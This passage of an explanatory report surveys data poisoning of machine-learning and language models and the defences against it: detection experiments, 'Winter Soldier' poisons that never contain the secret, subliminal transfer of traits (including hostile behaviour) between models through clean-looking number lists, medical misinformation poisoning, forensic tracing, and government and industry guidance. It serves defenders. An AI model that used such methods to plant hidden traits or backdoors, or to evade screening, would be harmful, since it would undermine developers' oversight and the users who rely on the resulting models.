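The argument for this assumption is that a backdoor has to be strong to work. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. I see no easy way around this argument in principle, but measuring strength takes a lot of computation.

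For each experiment, the researchers trained 100,000 small image models, each on a random part of the CIFAR-10 photographs, usually half. They used these models to estimate how much including each picture in the training data affected the predictions for every other picture. The detector then searched for groups of pictures that strongly supported one another and removed the 10% of pictures that appeared most often in such groups (20% in one experiment).

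They ran eight experiments, with 1.5% to 10% of the pictures poisoned. Without a defence, the models correctly classified 11% to 76% of pictures containing the trigger. After filtering with the new detector, they correctly classified 83% to 85%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Spectral signatures gave much less consistent results, from 13% to 86%. A rival method that relies on the assumption in the third row of the table did slightly better than the new detector in six experiments and worse in two.

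The new assumption also failed once. In an experiment with 5% poison, the models were trained on half of the dataset, which already contained so many poisoned pictures that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. A poisoned picture ranked above a clean one by strength only 61% of the time. Training the models on 30% of the data instead raised this to 99%. The researchers could diagnose the fault because they knew which pictures were poisoned, but a real defender would not have that information.

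Lineage records can help even when each picture looks natural. If most of the pictures of cats in hats came from one account in one week, that is worth investigating. The developer can also test the trained model by adding hats, balls and other common objects to pictures of other things. If the model labels dogs in hats as cats, the remedy is to add pictures of dogs in hats to the training data, whether or not anyone planted the pattern.

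### Lessons that no record contains

Searching a dataset for a trigger or a harmful instruction can miss poisoning because that text need not appear in the data, as Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier*. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a language model on it.

Researchers chose secret prompts and responses made of random tokens and kept both out of the training data. They then used a program to generate other texts that would affect a model's parameters in a similar way to training on the secret itself. The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned.

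To test a model, the researchers entered a secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely continuations. For an unpoisoned model, this would be true of about one token in 2,457 (20 out of a vocabulary of 49,136). The largest model matched so many tokens that the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison made no significant difference to scores on standard tests, although some scores were modest even without it because the models had trained so briefly.

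The attacker must know the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and general design, and must have a similar model trained on clean data. The poison transferred between models of different sizes, but the study did not test other tokenizers or training after pretraining.

The poisoned texts were also easy to spot, since they read as jumbled words and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues don't report how much clean text the classifier would also have rejected. For now, a search for the secret would miss their poisoned texts, but an ordinary curation pipeline would probably catch them.

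Text written by a language model can pass on one of the model's traits even when the text looks clean. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that was not in the required format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but without the trait. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher without the trait had no such effect.

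Harmful traits also passed through. One teacher model had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but student models trained on the lists still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions. Language models asked to screen the data could not reliably detect the trait.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that if both models start with the same parameters and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small training step on anything the teacher writes can't move the student away from the teacher. The signal lies in how the numbers relate to one particular set of parameters, not in what they mean, so people can't find it by reading the data.

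*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf et al., 2025) traced most of the transfer to a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. The effect therefore looks fragile, at least for simple preferences. But finding those tokens requires comparing the teacher with others, so a developer has to know where the text came from.

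Here a lineage record can reveal a risk that no inspection of the content can. If the record names the model that generated the text, the developer can check whether that model and the one to be trained share a base model. If they do, the developer can test the generating model for unwanted traits first, or use a model from another family instead. The common entry "ChatGPT, version unspecified" is too vague for this check. Testing the student model after training is still worthwhile, but the tests have to cover the trait, and few developers would think to test for a preference for owls.

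### False statements in ordinary prose

A false medical claim can have normal grammar, length and vocabulary. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage such claims do by replacing part of The Pile, a public training dataset, with articles containing medical misinformation and training models on the result.

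Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content in a model's answers by 4.8%. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge, so those scores would not have revealed the poisoning.

The researchers also built a fact checker around a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations such as which drug treats which disease. A program extracts the medical relations from a passage, looks for each one in the graph and flags the passage if it finds no match. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 85.7%, so about 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision).

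They applied this check to what the models wrote, not to the training data. A developer could run the same program on medical documents before training, but false alarms would matter more. If half of the passages in the test were harmful, a precision of 80% corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 23%. At that rate, in a collection where one document in 1,000 is false, only about 0.4% of the flagged documents would be false. The check would also flag true findings that are too new for the graph, and it works only for subjects where somebody has already recorded the facts. No database could refute the preferences for one brand over another that were planted in web comments, because they are not factual claims.

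Controlling the sources may be more practical for medical text. A developer can take most of it from edited journals and reference works, and give less weight to medical claims on open web pages. After training, doctors can read the model's free-text answers on subjects that attract misinformation, since multiple-choice tests missed the damage here.

### What a clean result means

When a check finds nothing, attacks that it would probably have caught are unlikely. To identify those attacks, the company has to calculate the chance of detecting them. For example, it could do this for the check that compares supplier C's spam share with that of the other four suppliers, using a p-value threshold of 0.01.

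| Spam messages relabelled at C | Chance that the test flags C |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 200 | 72% |
| 300 | 98% |

Suppose that before the test, the company thought there was a 5% chance that someone at C had relabelled 200 messages, and otherwise assumed C was honest. If C passes, that chance falls to about 1.5%. For an attack with 50 messages, it falls only from 5% to 4.9%, so the company learns almost nothing about small attacks.

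Reading a random sample can only put an upper bound on the share of bad records. If that share is p, a sample of n records contains no bad ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A company that reads 3,000 messages and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% are bad, or 100 messages in the purchase of 100,000. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 0.1% is 100,000 documents, 400 times as many as the 250 that were enough for a backdoor. Ruling out 250 with the same confidence would require reading about 1.2 million documents. General batch tests do no better, because of the sample-size limit described earlier.

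Even that calculation assumes that readers can recognise a bad record. They would recognise spam labelled as legitimate, but not a correctly labelled notice about parking rebates or a list of numbers from a model with a hidden trait.

Passing several checks can be little better evidence of clean data than passing one if the checks share a weakness. The attacks by Koh and colleagues got past all five filters because each one looked for records that stand out. A hash comparison, a test of the trained model and a check on who supplied the data have different weaknesses, so passing all three is better evidence than passing three outlier filters.

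The company can put all this in its record of each check. For C's next delivery, the staff might write that the files match the version C signed, that the label test had a 72% chance of catching 200 relabelled messages, that C declared no synthetic text, and that nobody tested for correctly labelled triggers. If researchers later describe a new kind of attack, the staff can look up which deliveries they need to check again.

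## Acting on a warning, and what guidance and law require

When supplier C's spam share fails the comparison with the other suppliers, the company doesn't yet know whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or a harmless change in C's mail. It has to find out without destroying evidence or throwing away good data from the 20,000 messages it had planned to train on.

### From a warning to a decision

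The company should first freeze the dataset. It should make the flagged version read-only, record its Merkle root, and save the label history, the processing logs and the version of the test that flagged it. Otherwise someone may correct labels during the investigation, and nobody will be able to reproduce the result. The company should also postpone any training run that would use the data.

Next, the company quarantines the delivery in storage that the training program can't read. In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners advise against storing suspicious data at all. That makes sense for the database that feeds training runs, but it is better to keep a sealed copy, because a company that deletes its only copy can't find out who changed the labels or search for the same pattern elsewhere.

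Staff then look for faults in the company's own pipeline. They compare the delivery with C's signed hash, check the record counts at each step, and process C's original file again. If a new import script had read empty labels as "legitimate", the spam share would have fallen without any attack, and running the old script would have restored it. Here the hashes match and the second run also gives 19%, so the labels must have arrived that way. The company can ask C whether its customers have changed, preferably without alerting the labelling team.

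If no fault explains the result, people review a sample without knowing the detector's scores, because a reviewer who knew them might label borderline messages from a bank as scams. In the earlier calculation, the record detector flagged 378 of C's messages, 180 of them poisoned. A reviewer could relabel 100 of the flagged messages, mixed with 100 unflagged messages that C had labelled legitimate. If honest labellers get 1% of labels wrong, the reviewer should find about 48 wrong labels among the flagged messages and about one among the others.

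Staff can use the confirmed cases to search the same source more widely. If the 48 mislabelled messages all contain "parking rebate" and came through labeller 3's account, staff can examine every message with that phrase, every label the account changed, and C's earlier deliveries, regardless of how the detector scored them. This should turn up the 20 poisoned messages that the detector missed. Forward tracing then shows which other datasets contain the poisoned messages and which models were trained on them.

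If the review finds nothing wrong, the company releases the delivery and records why. If it finds wrong labels, correcting them is usually better than removing the messages. Labeller 3's account changed 260 labels, including 60 honest corrections, so undoing all the changes would bring back 60 errors. Relabelling the 260 messages by hand takes about 43 minutes at ten seconds each. The repaired messages are valuable because they teach the filter that "parking rebate" is a sign of spam.

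Removal makes more sense when nobody can establish the correct content. Discarding the whole delivery would also remove 19,800 good messages, but it may be justified if C can't explain who had access to the account. After a repair or a partial removal, the company signs the result as a new version and runs the checks again, because a hurried repair can introduce new errors.

### Setting the threshold

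The company has to decide beforehand how strong a warning must be to start this process. Suppose a review costs $500 and a false alarm costs another $1,000 in good data delayed or discarded. A missed attack costs $100,000, and the company guesses that one delivery in 100 contains 200 relabelled messages. The expected cost per delivery is roughly

0.99 × α × $1,500 + 0.01 × (1 − d) × $100,000

Here α is the p-value below which the company raises an alarm, and d is the chance that the test detects the attack. The formula leaves out the cost of reviewing real attacks, which adds at most $5. The figures below are for the test that compares C with the other four suppliers.

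| Threshold α | Chance of detection d | Cost of false alarms | Cost of missed attacks | Total per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | $297 | $30 | $327 |
| 0.05 | 89% | $74 | $110 | $184 |
| 0.01 | 72% | $15 | $280 | $295 |
| 0.001 | 45% | $1 | $550 | $551 |

Of these four thresholds, 0.05 is the cheapest. If a missed attack cost only $10,000, 0.01 would be cheapest, and if it cost $1 million, 0.2 would be. The guess about how often attacks happen matters as much as the cost of a missed attack, because the formula multiplies the two. Nobody knows the attack rate well, so the company should try several values for it.

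Reviewing individual web documents can cost more than the data is worth. Checking the flagged documents in the earlier web corpus would take 2,800 hours and cost $84,000 at $30 an hour, so a developer with plenty of text may prefer to delete those documents.

### When a model has already trained on the data

Amazon's advice to its cloud customers, *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, recommends keeping old versions of both data and models so that a company can quickly return to a good model. This works only if the company goes back far enough. In the slow attack described earlier, the number of relabelled messages grew over ten deliveries, so going back one version would restore a filter trained on nine poisoned deliveries.

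The old model also lacks whatever the newer one learned from unpoisoned data, so the company will normally retrain on the repaired dataset. Retraining a spam filter takes little compute. If the poison was in a language model's fine-tuning data, the developer can repeat the fine-tuning from the clean pretrained model.

Poison in pretraining data is much more expensive to undo. Because the data is shuffled, a developer who resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any poison would still have to repeat almost the whole run. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a run, the model trains on the first one, on average, after 1/251 of the data, or 0.4%.

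*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a way to repair models that summarise text without fully retraining them. The method uses influence functions, which estimate how a training record affects a model's performance on other examples. It scores every training record by its influence on 1,000 clean documents, then reverses the training on suspect records. Scoring takes less than an hour on one graphics processor for a model with 400 million parameters. A developer who uses such a method should still test the repaired model with the trigger, if it is known.

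### Tracing a failure back to the poisoned records

After an attack succeeds, investigators have an input that makes the model fail, which nobody had before training. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) proposed what they believed was the first method for using such an input to find poisoned records in a neural network's training data.

Their program groups the training records by their effect on the model's parameters. It then makes the model forget one group and tests it again on the input it got wrong. If the model is still at least as confident in the wrong answer, the program sets that group aside as not responsible for the error. It divides the remaining records into new groups and repeats the process until it finds no more groups to set aside.

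In one test on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the model's loss on the attacker's answer started at 0.09, meaning the model strongly favoured that answer. Making the model forget a clean group lowered the loss to 0.02, while making it forget a poisoned group raised the loss to 6.91, a gap large enough for the program to tell the groups apart easily.

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 failures for each. Precision was at least 98.4%, and the method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. A trace took between 2 and 209 minutes on average. When the researchers used spectral signatures for the same job, precision was 95.3% against a simple trigger in photographs but only 2.1% against an attack on a malware detector.

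Attackers who tried to hide from the tracing method mostly weakened their own attack. In one experiment, they altered poisoned photographs of faces so that the photographs' effect on the model looked more like that of clean photographs. The attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the tracing method's precision fell only to 95.9%.

The method identifies only records, so investigators still need provenance logs to trace them to a supplier or breached server. Precision matters a great deal because, as Shan and colleagues warn, a false positive can lead to a false accusation. Their image backdoors typically poisoned 10% of the training data, which is a large share.

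*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested much rarer poison in models that complete program code. Most of its attacks used 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones. The 2022 method missed between 17% and 89% of the poison, depending on the attack. The new method, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%.

CodeTracer starts with one unsafe completion reported by a user. A language model describes what makes the code unsafe, and an encoder finds the 500 training examples with the most similar code. The language model then checks whether each example does the same unsafe thing. After the researchers removed the examples CodeTracer identified, the attacks worked at most 3% of the time. A trace took up to 47 seconds and cost about $0.33.

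The study reports a false-positive rate of 0.00 in one test, rounded from 40 wrongly identified examples out of 80,000. Only 20 examples were poisoned, so about two thirds of the examples that CodeTracer identified were clean. That is good enough for a list that a person will review, but not for accusing a supplier. Gao and colleagues also recommend human review because an attacker could report a made-up failure.

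CodeTracer depends on the poisoned examples containing the same kind of unsafe code as the completion, so it would be of little use against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait that its training data doesn't contain. An alternative is to compare how records change the model. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (October 2026) did this with gradients, which describe how training on a record would adjust the model's parameters. They calculated compressed gradients for 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors.

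The researchers tested whether a gradient-based score could trace a model's harmful answers on general subjects to the insecure code that had caused them. The score ranked an insecure example above a secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. These weren't poisoning attacks, and half of the examples were insecure, so finding 20 bad records among 80,000 would be far harder.

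*IF-GUIDE* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It used standard influence functions to score how much training data contributed to a small language model's toxic output. Removing up to 10% of the data based on these scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%.

In federated learning, many devices help train a shared model without handing over their data, so the developer has no records to search. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how to trace a failure to the participants responsible.

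### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA and its partners, among them the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommend keeping a signed, append-only database that records where data came from and how it changed. They also recommend that anyone who revises a dataset sign the new version.

Before an organisation takes in outside data, it should check the data as far as possible for malicious or inaccurate material, then sign what it accepts. If it permanently crops or resizes an image, it should store the result as a new entry. At the start of a training run, it should verify the database's certificate. If verification fails, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database for changes.

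They also recommend anomaly detection during data preparation, and sanitisation, such as filtering and normalisation, before every training or fine-tuning run. Repeating these steps makes sense because an organisation may have added data or learned of a new attack since the last run.

The certificate check would not stop the attacker inside C, because the poisoned data carries a valid signature. The filters would have to catch it, and the NSA and its partners call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" for which they can't yet prescribe precise methods. They suggest asking data suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but C's managers could sign such a statement in good faith if they didn't know about the poison.

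Later research casts doubt on the agencies' advice to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Five months after that advice, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor barely changed with the amount of clean text, so adding clean data in general is a poor defence against backdoors.

Adding the right clean data should work better. A thousand correctly labelled spam messages containing "parking rebate" would contradict C's 200, whereas a million messages without that phrase would not. But the company would need to know the trigger to do this. The agencies also suggest making slightly altered copies of existing records, but if the company made five copies of every message without first finding the poison, it would turn 200 poisoned messages into 1,200.

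None of these measures is compulsory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt them. A customer can make them binding by contract, for example by requiring C to sign every delivery and keep a history of its labels.

### Amazon, NIST and OWASP

Amazon's guidance is closer to a checklist for engineers. AWS tells customers to record who changed the data, what they changed and when; to look for outliers and wrong labels before training; and to watch for shifts in the data. It also recommends testing each new model against earlier ones on the same data. This comparison should reveal a drop in accuracy but probably not a backdoor. Several steps use Amazon's products, but a company could carry them out with other tools.

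In AI 100-2, its guide to research on attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) is franker about what the defences can't do. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and suggests access controls, data validation and records that attest to a dataset's origin and integrity. It notes that sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and concludes that attackers have to balance success against the risk of detection.

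That trade-off is less reassuring for large language models. NIST published the guide in March 2025, before Souly and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed by poisoning only a tiny share of the training data.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) is one entry in a list of ten security risks for applications that use language models. It recommends ten measures, including vetting suppliers, tracking the origin of data, keeping versions of datasets and filtering out anomalies. It also suggests storing information from users in a separate database that the model can search, so that the developer can correct the information without retraining the model. This works well for facts that change often, but it doesn't stop someone from poisoning the database.

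OWASP also recommends watching the training loss for signs of poisoning. This could reveal a large attack, but 250 documents spread through a pretraining run would hardly affect the average loss. The advice from OWASP, Amazon, and the NSA and its partners doesn't include a recommended false-positive rate, so each company must set its own thresholds.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these precautions, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance* reproduces, requires developers to manage their training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. That management must cover how they collected the data and where it came from. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete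 and free of errors.

Article 15(5) deals with poisoning directly. It requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. Neither article prescribes hashes, signatures or a particular statistical test. A developer could use lineage records and test results as evidence of compliance, but they would not by themselves prove that the measures were adequate.

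These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The European Commission's *Article 10* marks the passages that the amendment changed.

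The spam company probably has no duty under either article, because an ordinary spam filter is not a high-risk system. The Act covers general-purpose models, including large language models, in a separate chapter.

### What developers disclose about their screening

Some developers describe their filters only in general terms. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) mentions filtering for data quality, personal information and harmful content. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) lists deduplication and classification among its data-cleaning methods. Neither includes a measured detection rate for poisoned data. The NSA and its partners would ideally like developers to provide such evidence, for example test results. Without it, an outsider can't judge how well the filters would work against an attack.

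The Allen Institute for AI has disclosed much more about its open dataset Dolma 3, which allowed Graf and colleagues to test the filters on poisoned pages. An attacker could run the same tests before an attack, but outside researchers can also find weaknesses that developers can fix before training the next model.
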